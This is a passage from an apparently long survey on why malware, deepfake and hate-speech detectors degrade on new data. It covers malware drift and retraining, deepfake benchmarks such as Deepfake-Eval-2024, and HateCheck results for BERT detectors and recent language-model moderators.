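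Joyce and colleagues evaluated a malware detector on an ordinary test and two harder ones. In one of the harder tests, the malware came from 75 families that were absent from training. In the other, it consisted of 6,315 files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first, though at least five did later. The detector's score was the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of malware detected. It scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the initially undetected files. This measure falls when malware is rarer, and malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 1% to 2% of the other two, so the drop from 0.997 exaggerates how much worse the detector did on the harder tests. Rarity can't explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.572, because malware made up a larger share of the test with the lower score.

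Joyce and colleagues infer that their detector handles new versions of known families well and has trouble mainly with new families. Their evidence for the first claim is indirect, since they did not test the known families separately. *AndroTruth* (2025) trained systems on earlier samples and tested them on later ones from the same families. When the samples were split at 2020, one system's accuracy was 11.5%, far below its accuracy on shuffled data. But that system had to name the family, which is much harder than separating malware from harmless apps, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

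The losses are severe over longer periods. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained six types of model, from decision trees to transformers (the neural networks behind language models), on Android apps from 2013. With static features, the models' F1 scores were 0.88 to 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.39 to 0.44 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.28 to 0.36 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Most of the drop happened within four years. Changes in malware were only part of the cause, because the features of harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than those of malicious apps.

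AUC fell much less than F1. For one of the tree-based models, AUC went from 0.98 in 2014 to 0.84 for 2018 to 2025, while F1 dropped from 0.92 to 0.36. The model still ranked most malicious apps above most harmless ones, so some of the drop in F1 may have come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

#### Watching behaviour, and using language models

If variants keep their behaviour, a detector that watches programs run should stay accurate for longer. Saul and colleagues tested this on Windows files from September 2019 to September 2020, using records of what each program did in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running suspicious software. They gave the records of 4,307 malicious files from the first month to Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, and had it write a rule for each suspicious behaviour. They kept the 8,648 of 13,998 rules that passed their checks, one of which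 was that a rule must not match any of 7,006 harmless files. The complete system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, a detector that uses static features and the language model's own reading of the record.

After a year, the static detector's F1 had fallen from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was still 0.975. Checking the rules was essential. When Gemini judged records on its own, it caught 96% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of harmless files, compared with 0.03% for Trident.

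Behavioural records alone did not help. In the same study, a tree-based detector trained directly on lists of behaviours had an average F1 of 0.945, below the static detector's 0.966. In the Android test by Kamol and colleagues, models with behavioural features dropped to between 0.25 and 0.33 on the latest apps, no better than the static ones. A detector can learn shortcuts from a record of behaviour as easily as from a file. Trident's advantage seems to come from rules that describe something suspicious in itself, and perhaps also from Gemini's training data, because the model is years newer than the malware in the test. The Trident test excluded nearly half of the harmless files in the original collection because they had no usable sandbox record.

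Other systems built on language models show the same slower decline:

- *AsmRAG* (2026) compares a program's code with similar code from known malware. Over test files from June 2023 to December 2024 its F1 went from 0.968 to 0.951, while that of a detector with EMBER features went from 0.948 to 0.905.
- *Moirae* (2026) runs Android apps and has language-model agents judge what happens. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, a period in which an older detector fell from 92% to 62%. But its detection rate was down to about 77% in 2021, partly because some malware did nothing suspicious while the system was watching.

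*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tests S1Mal, a detector built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, on nine months of Windows malware without retraining it. In the month when a comparison detector did worst, catching 84% of the malware, S1Mal caught 92%. All of that malware was older than the language model, though, so the model's training data may have included the files or reports about them, a problem the paper discusses more openly than most. When the researchers tested their detectors on another collection with the old thresholds, they missed about half the malware. The scores still ranked the files usefully, and the researchers propose setting a new threshold using labelled files from the new source.

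### Retraining and choosing what to label

Changing the share of malware in the training data can help without any new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues raised it from 10% to 25% for Drebin, which made the detector more likely to flag an app. Over two years it missed 2,815 malicious apps instead of 3,851, but false alarms rose from 965 to 2,156. That is slightly more than one extra false alarm for each extra malicious app caught, and the AUT rose only from 0.58 to 0.62.

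Larger gains require people to examine new apps. The most thorough approach is to label every new app and retrain each month. Active learning takes less work because analysts label only a selection, in this study the apps whose classifications were least certain. Pendlebury and colleagues tested both approaches on Drebin, along with a system that gives no decision on unfamiliar apps.

| Repair over 24 months | Apps that people must examine | AUT of F1 |
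|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 709 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| Label the least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 |
| Refuse to decide on unfamiliar apps | 10,283 | 0.72 |

The first 709 labels improved the score by 0.13, and the last 54,000 added nothing. Over the four years that Kan and colleagues studied, extra labels kept helping for longer. Drebin's AUT was 0.63 with 1% of apps labelled, 0.76 with 25% and 0.79 with all 201,490 labelled. Even with full monthly retraining, Drebin scored well below the 0.91 it had reached on shuffled data in the original study.

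Whether 1% is manageable depends on the number of apps. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's store and that an average company can examine 80 a day. One per cent of 10,000 is 100, which is more than such a company could examine.

Antivirus verdicts also need about a year to settle, according to research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues, who ended their collection in 2016 so that the verdicts would be stable. A company retraining every month would have had to use labels that had not yet settled, so its results would probably be worse than the table suggests. For example, a company that trusted the first scans would have added the initially undetected files in EMBER2024 to its training data as harmless.

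The same amount of labeling also becomes less effective over time. Kamol and colleagues tested a 2023 active-learning method that requires labeling 400 apps a month, or five days' work at 80 a day. Its F1 with static features was 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on those from 2018 to 2025. The last score is about twice that of the unrepaired models on the latest apps. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed schedule with retraining whenever a monitor detects drift. This could save work when there is little drift, but it depends on the monitor detecting the change.

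### Refusing to decide

Instead of guessing about an unfamiliar app, a detector can put it in quarantine until an analyst has looked at it. Transcend, a system that Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, decides when to do this with a method called conformal evaluation. It first measures how unlike the known members of a class a new app is. It then compares that value with the values for reference apps whose class is already known:

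p = reference apps at least as unusual as the new one ÷ all reference apps

Suppose the detector classifies an app as harmless, but only 4 of 1,000 harmless reference apps are at least as unusual. The app's p-value is then 0.004, which is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the system withholds the verdict. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and tested a revised version, Transcendent, on five years of malware.

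In the two-year test with Drebin, quarantine raised the AUT from 0.58 to 0.72, about as much as active learning did with labels for 709 apps, or 1% of the total. But it held back 10,283 apps, one in seven, and the 0.72 covers only the apps that were not quarantined. With MaMaDroid, quarantining 3,595 apps lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.28. Over four years, Transcendent quarantined 29,391 apps and raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.54. The AUT of the neural network with Drebin's features rose more, from 0.49 to 0.61, with 35,127 apps quarantined.

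Unlike retraining, refusal can stop a suspicious app before anyone knows what it is. But it works only if the apps the detector misclassifies look unusual, and malware that closely imitates ordinary apps may not. Methods that look for unfamiliar inputs can also go out of date. The second repair that Kamol and colleagues tried with 400 labels a month was CADE, which picks out samples that differ from the training data. With static features, CADE's F1 fell from 0.92 on the 2014 apps to 0.21 on those from 2018 to 2025, lower than the score of any static model that had received no new labels.

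## Deepfake detectors and new ways of making fakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. A detector can't check whether the event shown happened, so it relies on traces left by the tool that made the fake, and a new tool may leave different ones. Malware developers change their programs partly to get past detectors. People who build image, video and voice generators mostly want better output, but their improvements can also help fakes get past detectors.

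### Traces that detectors pick up

Many image generators compute a small picture and then enlarge it. Suppose a generator doubles every pixel, so that brightness values of 40 and 70 become a row of 40, 40, 70, 70. A camera might record 40, 43, 68, 71. A detector trained on both kinds of picture can learn to treat pairs of equal neighbours as a sign of a generated image. If the next version of the generator blends between the two values instead, the row becomes 40, 50, 60, 70. The picture looks much the same to a viewer, but it has no equal pairs, so the detector misses it.

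Real generators enlarge pictures in more complicated ways, but they still leave regularities between neighbouring pixels. The 2024 detector NPR relies on these regularities, as Ding, Wang and colleagues explain in *AIGI-26* (2026). Other detectors measure the strength of a picture's broad and fine patterns, much as PDQ does, because some generators leave unusual peaks in these measurements. Resizing or rotating a photograph can leave similar patterns, so such a detector can mistake a resized photograph for a generated image. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) therefore used only uncompressed images that had not been processed afterwards.

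In a face swap, software pastes a new face into real footage and blends the edge. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) argues that detectors of face fakes use this blending as a shortcut. One of its experiments trained a detector called BlenD on 25,000 real images and 25,000 imitation fakes made by blending rather than with a deepfake tool. BlenD reached an average AUC of 0.913 on actual deepfakes without having trained on any. That supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that detectors could miss a face generated together with the rest of the picture, because it has no pasted edge.

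When someone speaks on camera, a detector can also compare the lip movements with the sound. Dubbed footage resembles a deepfake on this test because the lips don't match the words, even though nobody has altered the picture.

A new tool is more likely to leave the same traces as an old one if the two are similar. In 2020 Wang and colleagues published a detector trained on images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs are an older kind of generator that learns by competing with a second network, which tries to recognise its output. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that the detector was 100% accurate on ProGAN and 70% to 92% accurate on five other GANs. Its accuracy was only 54% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%, on DALL-E, an early OpenAI generator, and on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

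### What compression does to the traces

Platforms compress most of what people upload. JPEG software, for example, breaks each block of 8 × 8 pixels into broad and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each, usually more coarsely for the finer ones. Suppose a broad pattern that belongs to a face has a strength of 84, and the software rounds it to the nearest 10. It becomes 80, and the face looks the same. If a fine pattern left by the generator has a strength of 3 and the software rounds it to the nearest 20, it becomes 0 and the trace is lost. Compression also adds patterns at the edges of the blocks, which *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) identifies as another source of error.

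*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy detectors lose when images from seven recent generators are compressed or blurred. NPR's accuracy was 89% on the original images, 78% at a JPEG quality of 75 and 68% at a quality of 50. ForgeLens fell from 84% at a quality of 90 to 55% at 50, while LTD lost nothing at 75 but fell from 93% to 78% at 50. Strong blurring lowered B-Free's accuracy from 92% to 70% but had almost no effect on Effort's. So the loss depends a great deal on which traces a detector uses.

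Detectors can also learn to rely on compression during training. In GenImage, a popular image collection, the real and generated images were compressed differently. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduced the difference by compressing all the generated images, and *Déjà VAE* (2026) re-saved every test image in the same format. Without such a correction, a detector could learn to treat compressed images as real, and would then be less likely to flag a fake that was compressed when someone posted it online.

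Developers can train detectors on compressed copies, but *TrueFake* (2025) points out that platforms often change how they process images, so the detectors need repeated adjustment. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes imitating a platform's video compression from a small set of shared videos, so that developers could produce realistic training copies without uploading every video.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

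In most academic tests, researchers make the fakes themselves. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) instead tested seven detectors on deepfake videos from the internet and concluded that such detectors were not ready for use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with fakes from 2024 and added audio and still images.

Their material came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked suspicious media. Journalists and fact-checkers used it from April 2024, and the general public from September. Users uploaded files, sent links or tagged a bot on X, and the team added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. The team then removed duplicates, along with pictures and videos without realistic faces. This left 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

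Three people experienced in this work and four research interns labelled the items. They looked for the original source, consulted fact-checking organisations and examined the media for signs of AI, such as malformed hands or lips out of sync with the sound. They excluded any items they could not label. The dataset is probably harder to classify than an average sample of online media, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, though the exclusions will have removed some of the hardest cases.

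Chandra and colleagues then tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium. The table compares the detectors' AUC on the data from their original publications and on the new collection. The last column gives their AUC on 40% of the collection after fine-tuning (further training) on the other 60%.

| Medium | Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
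| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The figures in the table agree for audio and images but give 41% for video. These percentages understate the losses, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The audio detectors' average fell from 0.997 to 0.513, so their advantage over guessing shrank from 0.497 to 0.013, a loss of about 97%. Two detectors that compare sound with picture also fell, to 0.58 and 0.42, after scoring between 0.85 and 0.98 on older collections.

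#### Fine-tuning and commercial detectors

Fine-tuning substantially improved all three audio detectors and two of the three video detectors. The image detectors gained little, perhaps because they had fewer than 1,200 images to learn from. UFD still flagged every image, real or fake. It is unclear whether NPR improved, because the main results give a value of 0.73 and the supplement gives 0.55. The test data came from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so the results don't show how the detectors would do on the fakes of 2025.

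Some variants remained difficult even after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Fine-tuning reduced that gap to 5%, but the detectors were still 35% less accurate on videos with alterations outside the face, such as a changed object or location, than on the rest. Adding background music to a faked speech doesn't change who supposedly said what, but fine-tuned audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music and missed many more of the fakes among them.

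The team also tested the December 2024 versions of 22 commercial detectors. The best video detector was right 78% of the time, with an AUC of 0.79, and the second best was right only 66% of the time. The best audio detector was right 89% of the time, with an AUC of 0.93. The two best image detectors were right 82% and 86% of the time. They rarely flagged real images as fake but missed between 20% and 30% of the fakes. Chandra and colleagues think commercial detectors outperform open-source ones mainly because of better training data, since some open-source detectors came close after fine-tuning.

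The audio result should be given less weight because commercial detectors helped to produce some of the labels on which they were later tested. When the labellers could not tell from a recording's sources whether it was real, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

#### The comparison with human experts

Chandra and colleagues conclude that no detector matched a human analyst, whose accuracy they put at 90% or more. They did not test analysts, but based the figure on a check in which the head of the labelling team reviewed a random tenth of the other members' labels. The two labels differed for 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images. In most of these cases one label was "unknown", and direct conflicts between "real" and "fake" occurred in at most 2.1%.

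Two people can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not establish accuracy. The analysts could also search the web for the original footage or decline to answer, while a detector had only the file and had to give a verdict. The comparison shows that investigating an item works better than running these detectors on it, but not that experts would do better by looking or listening alone.

### Leaving a generator out of training

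To estimate how a detector will do on a tool that doesn't exist yet, researchers can withhold an existing one. With *K* generators, they train the detector on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until each has had its turn. If *a*ₖ is the accuracy on generator *k* when it was absent from training, the average is

A = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ) / *K*

with the sum running over all *K* generators. Accuracies of 90%, 85% and 59% on three withheld generators give an average of 78%. The 59% matters as much as the average, because the next tool may resemble the generator that caused the trouble.

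*UniGADD* (2026) ran a harder version of the test, withholding between 3 and 13 generators from training at once, with ten random selections for each number. Its detector was right on 92.5% of images from generators in the training data and on an average of 83.6% of images from withheld ones. Withholding 13 generators instead of 3 lowered accuracy on the withheld generators by 15 percentage points for this detector and by 31 points for an older one.

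Such tests can still be too easy. If someone withholds one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of generators, but leaves three others in the training data, the detector has already seen images from similar generators. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) therefore tests separately on new collections that share many generators with the training data and on a different family of generators, for instance by training on GANs and testing on diffusion models. A randomly withheld generator may also be older than those in the training data, as in the shuffled malware tests.

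*Déjà VAE* sets the detection threshold using only real images, because whoever runs a detector knows what real pictures look like but not which generator will come next. It then reports the average detection rate across generators and the rate for the generator with the lowest detection rate, both at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Results on generators of 2025 and 2026

Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and matched them with as many real images of similar subjects. They tested 15 published detectors as their developers had released them. Most were right about half the time, usually because they labelled almost everything as real. AIDE, from 2025, correctly labelled 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones. Lowering the threshold would have helped little, since the scores barely ranked generated images above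 real ones.

The detector that Wang and colleagues built in 2020 caught 9.4% of the generated images. After retraining on 5% of the new collection, the same design correctly classified 84.8% of the remaining images, more than most designs from 2025 and 2026. The best result, 88.5%, came from MAFDNet, which Ding and colleagues designed themselves. Much of the original failure therefore came from old training data, not the detectors' design. But all 26 generators supplied images for both training and testing. On two other collections, which included generators absent from training, MAFDNet's accuracy was 69.8% and 68.3%, and the 2020 design's was 66.1% and 68.0%.

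Much of this drop came from real photographs mistaken for fakes. LTD had reached 87.1% after retraining, but on DailyBench, one of the other collections, it wrongly flagged 90% of the real images while catching 94% of the fakes. Both collections draw their real images from the same large pool, so the cause may be how the researchers selected or processed them.

DailyBench contains one set of images from seven generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, and another of real photographs in which a model has replaced or removed something. Jiang and colleagues retrained detectors on images from a single modern generator, Qwen-Image, then tested them on both sets and on older collections of pictures from the web. All figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real and on fake images.

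| Detector | New generators, before retraining | New generators, after | Edited photographs, after | Older web collections, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 50% | 79% | 53% | 63% |
| NPR | 68% | 89% | 61% | 55% |
| LTD | 56% | 93% | 61% | 60% |
| DINO-Det | 77% | 93% | 59% | 72% |
| FPD (their own) | 80% | 96% | 63% | 85% |

The second column of figures contains the most encouraging result in these studies. Training on one modern generator carried over to others of about the same age, even though only one of the seven was a version of Qwen-Image. It carried over much less to edited photographs, where most of the picture is real, and for most detectors poorly to older fakes from other sources.

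Results also vary sharply from one new generator to the next. Before retraining, ForgeLens caught 98.9% of the GPT-Image 2 pictures and none of those from Nano Banana 2, and it flagged no real images as fake in either test. The sets were small, but chance can't explain a difference of that size. Presumably GPT-Image 2 leaves a trace that ForgeLens had learned from earlier generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports its FOX detector's scores on 33 generators that were not in the training data. FOX scored 99.7 out of 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, but 76.3 on GPT-Image 2 and 72.9 on the version before it.

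People are also losing clues that help them spot fakes. The labellers of Deepfake-Eval-2024 counted misspelled or reversed lettering as a sign of AI, but GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 produce much better lettering than early generators did, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

### Larger and more varied training sets

Detectors may fail on new generators because they were trained on images from too few generators. Park and Owens (2024) made the best-documented case for this in *Community Forensics*. They gathered 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, most of them variants of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had shared online. Their detector correctly classified 89.2% of images from 21 generators it had not trained on, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Imagen 3. The 2020 detector scored 51.3% on the same test.

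To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers kept the number of training images at 100,000 and changed only the number of generators, from 3 to 3,333. Accuracy rose steadily and began to level off at about 1,000 generators. It rose even on images from GANs, although all the generators used for training were diffusion models. In another comparison, training on images from 1,000 randomly chosen generators gave better results than training on the same number of images from 10 popular ones.

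Training on many generators is not enough by itself, however. A detector trained on an earlier collection of 140 generators scored 56.2% on Park and Owens's test, while one trained on eight scored 81.8%. The eight supplied far more images and included Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which are related to several generators in the test. *So-Fake* (2025) likewise found that a detector trained on one family of generators did poorly on fakes outside its training collection, and that more data helped as long as the mix stayed broad.

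The evidence on face fakes is more mixed. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* describes earlier work with ScaleDF, a collection covering 102 ways of faking faces, in which detection improved predictably as the amount and variety of fakes grew. But when *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million ScaleDF items to 2.3 million others, the AUC on public deepfake tests dropped by 4.9%. BlenD did well without training on any deepfakes, and its results improved little beyond about 5,000 real training files.

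*Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) found that detectors trained on older data still worked well on newer academic collections. It attributes good results to varied training data and to pairing each fake with the real video it was made from, which leaves the detector fewer incidental differences to learn. It also found that academic collections had not become much harder over the years. That fits with the collapse in detectors' performance on Deepfake-Eval-2024, since a detector can do well on ten academic collections that resemble one another and still fail on what people post.

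It is less clear whether the gains from variety last into the next generation of tools. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a developers' account of a detector that they keep updating, reports an AUC of 0.997 on Adobe's Firefly Image 2, one of the generators in Park and Owens's test. That generator was several years old by 2026, so the result shows that detectors can catch up with a known tool but not that they can keep ahead of new ones. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested Park and Owens's detector, so its accuracy on the generators of 2026 is still unknown. Park and Owens advised against using detectors trained on their data to judge real cases, because the error rates were too high. At 89.2% accuracy, a detector gives about 108 wrong verdicts for every 1,000 images in a test like theirs.

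## Hate speech detectors and the HateCheck test

An accuracy figure like Park and Owens's 89.2% doesn't show what a detector's mistakes have in common. To find such patterns, researchers have written hundreds of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, each checking one ability, such as understanding the word "not". In these tests, detectors missed hateful statements after small changes of spelling or wording, and they flagged harmless posts that shared words with hateful ones.

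### What accuracy on collected posts conceals

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) define hate speech as abuse aimed at a group protected on grounds such as religion, race, sex or disability, or at people for belonging to such a group. The researchers trained two detectors, both built on the language model BERT, on two widely used collections of tweets. When tested on tweets from the same sources, the detectors classified 91.5% and 92.9% correctly.

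Those figures are less impressive than they look. Only 5.8% of the tweets in the first collection and 5.0% in the second were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 94.2% and 95.0% of the time. The detectors still did better than that program would have on macro F1, which averages the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. They scored 0.71 and 0.70, and the program would have scored 0.49.

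Macro F1 doesn't show which posts a detector gets wrong. Suppose one tweet in 200 quotes an insult to condemn it. A detector that flags every such tweet loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to miss in the total. A functional test, an idea from software engineering, avoids this by scoring each ability on its own set of cases.

### Choosing the functions and writing the cases

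To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Few interviewees had a technical background, but they knew moderation systems from long experience, and most had been targets of online hate. They most often raised concerns about counter-speech, in which someone answers or condemns a hateful post. One said the system flagged replies from "people […] quoting someone, calling that person out".

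This work produced 59 candidate functions, of which HateCheck tests 29. Eighteen cover forms of hate and 11 cover harmless look-alikes. The researchers dropped functions that depend on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, as well as those on which people disagree, such as hateful jokes. This makes the labels dependable but leaves out some of the hardest decisions that moderators make.

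Most of the cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, which the researchers filled with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Together with some cases written individually, this made 3,901 cases, with an average length of about nine words. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and all those made from the same templates, leaving 3,728 cases, of which 68.8% are hateful.

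### Results for four systems

The researchers tested their two BERT detectors and two commercial systems, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. The table gives the share of cases each system classified correctly for nine of the 29 functions. The stand-ins are set in an imaginary town forum that treats cyclists as a protected group.

| Function | Stand-in | Flag it? | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
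|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike | "I can't stand cyclists." | Yes | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Negated praise | "Cyclists are not welcome." | Yes | 85% | 61% | 96% | 3% |
| Spaces between letters | "I can't s t a n d cyclists." | Yes | 44% | 38% | 74% | 23% |
| Digits for letters | "I can't st4nd cyclists." | Yes | 48% | 44% | 68% | 16% |
| Negated hostility | "Nobody should be rude to cyclists." | No | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
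| Counter-speech with a quotation | "'I can't stand cyclists' is an unkind thing to say." | No | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Counter-speech without one | "Stop being rude about cyclists." | No | 29% | 30% | 18% | 79% |
| Reclaimed word | A cyclist's proud use of a rude nickname for cyclists | No | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Friendly mention | "I love cyclists." | No | 22% | 53% | 54% | 100% |

Altered spelling, which barely slows a human reader, roughly halved the share of hateful cases the BERT detectors caught. The errors on non-hateful look-alikes were worse. Perspective, the best system overall, wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences that negate a hostile statement. SiftNinja did well on most of the look-alikes only because it rarely flagged anything, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

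Across all the harmless cases in HateCheck, the first BERT detector had a false positive rate of 64%. Its rate on collected tweets was at most about 9%, even if every mistake it made there was a false positive. The 64% rate shows a weakness that didn't appear when the detector was tested on data from the same source as its training data, but it doesn't estimate the rate on a real platform, because HateCheck's harmless cases are deliberately difficult.

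The results for reclaimed words suggest that this detector had learned to label each word the same way regardless of context. It was right on all 15 harmless uses of one such word and wrong on all 47 uses of three others. In cases that differed only in the group named, it was right 35% of the time for women and 69% to 74% of the time for the other six groups. The second detector was right least often for disabled people, at 37%. The two detectors have the same design, so the difference presumably comes from the tweets they were trained on.

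### Minimal pairs

Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless case as a small edit of a hateful one, building on the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. The two cases form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ as little as possible but have different correct labels. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the edit changes the model's answer while the correct label stays the same. Gardner and colleagues advise writing the pairs without looking at any model's answers, so that the test doesn't just collect the weaknesses of one system.

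On the town forum, "Cyclists are a menace" and "Cyclists are not a menace" are a minimal pair, and only the first breaks the rules. Suppose a detector adds 0.6 for "cyclists", 0.7 for "menace" and −0.1 for "not", and flags any sentence that scores above 1. The sentences score 1.3 and 1.2, so it flags both. Its accuracy is 50% when each sentence is scored separately, but 0% when a pair counts as correct only if both sentences are classified correctly.

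A weight of −0.4 for "not" would bring the second sentence down to 0.9 and fix this pair. But the forum also has to keep "Cyclists are welcome" and hide "Cyclists are not welcome", which requires a weight for "not" that raises the score. No single weight can do both, so a detector that only adds up word weights will always fail on one of the two pairs.

This limit doesn't apply to BERT, which can combine words, but the first BERT detector still handled negation badly. It correctly flagged 85% of negated praise, but it also flagged 78% of friendly mentions, so it may have been reacting mostly to the name of the group.

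#### From single items to pairs

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and a detector is right on 90% of the 200 items. It has made 20 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different pair, they spoil 20 pairs and the detector gets 80% of pairs fully right. If the mistakes come two to a pair, they spoil only 10, and the figure is 90%. In general, for an accuracy *a* of at least 50%,

2*a* − 1 ≤ share of pairs fully right ≤ *a*

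If mistakes in the two halves were independent, the share would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A detector that catches every hateful sentence but flags a fifth of the look-alikes gets 80%, the bottom of the range.

In the film-review test by Gardner and colleagues, a BERT model classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. It got both reviews right in 77.8% of pairs, about as low as those two scores allow, so it almost never got both wrong. Each pair has one positive and one negative review, so getting only one right means giving both the same label. The edit therefore made no difference to the model's answer in roughly a fifth of the pairs. People did about equally well on both sets, scoring 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits.

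A single average over both halves of a test conceals a weakness, but the pair score is less useful when the test already reports the halves separately. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports a similar film-review test on DeepSeek Flash, a current language model, which was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edits. Multiplying the two gives 87.9%, and the measured pair score was 87.7%. The other models' pair scores were also within 0.8 percentage points of the product.

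### Language models as moderators in 2025 and 2026

Many moderation systems now ask a large language model whether a post is hateful instead of training a dedicated detector. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three openly available models on *HateCheck*. Llama-3 had largely overcome altered spelling, misclassifying only 8% of hateful statements with spaces between the letters and 6% of those with digits for letters. But it misclassified 94% of counter-speech that quotes hate and 71% of reclaimed words. Flan-T5 and Mistral were wrong on 85% and 77% of the same kind of counter-speech. Wang and Song cite *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial services, as evidence that deployed systems also penalise counter-speech and reclaimed words.

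Newer models do far better on HateCheck. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran all 3,728 cases on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 48% to 69% for the four systems in the original study. Quoted counter-speech remained a weak point for MiniMax, which wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases, but the first BERT detector had wrongly flagged about 127 of them.

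*HateCheck*'s cases have been on the public internet for years, so some of this improvement may be due to leakage. But memorised labels can't easily explain the pattern in the remaining errors. For the hateful templates, Wang and Song compared each model's miss rate on the version about women with its average miss rate on the versions about the other six groups. The rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher for Hy4 and 4.4 points higher for DeepSeek. For a template in which the speaker can't stand "[group] like you", Hy4 called the version about women a personal dislike and the version about trans people hate speech. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. These explanations may not describe the process that produced the model's answers.

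Giving the models a written definition did not close the gap. Wang and Song added *HateCheck*'s own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gap went from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's extra misses on statements about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanations included the fact that immigrants weren't on the list.

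Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases, when about three would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In 24 of these, the abuse targeted an individual or something other than a protected group. *HateCheck* labels such abuse as not hateful, but a platform might well want to remove it.

#### Results in other languages

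*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten languages but dropped reclaimed words, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, did the same for Southeast Asia, with cases that native speakers checked. Their tests in eight languages covered 12 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini and the related, openly available Gemma. They also trained the open models further on social media posts in each language. The table gives F1 scores.

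| Language | o3 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemma after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
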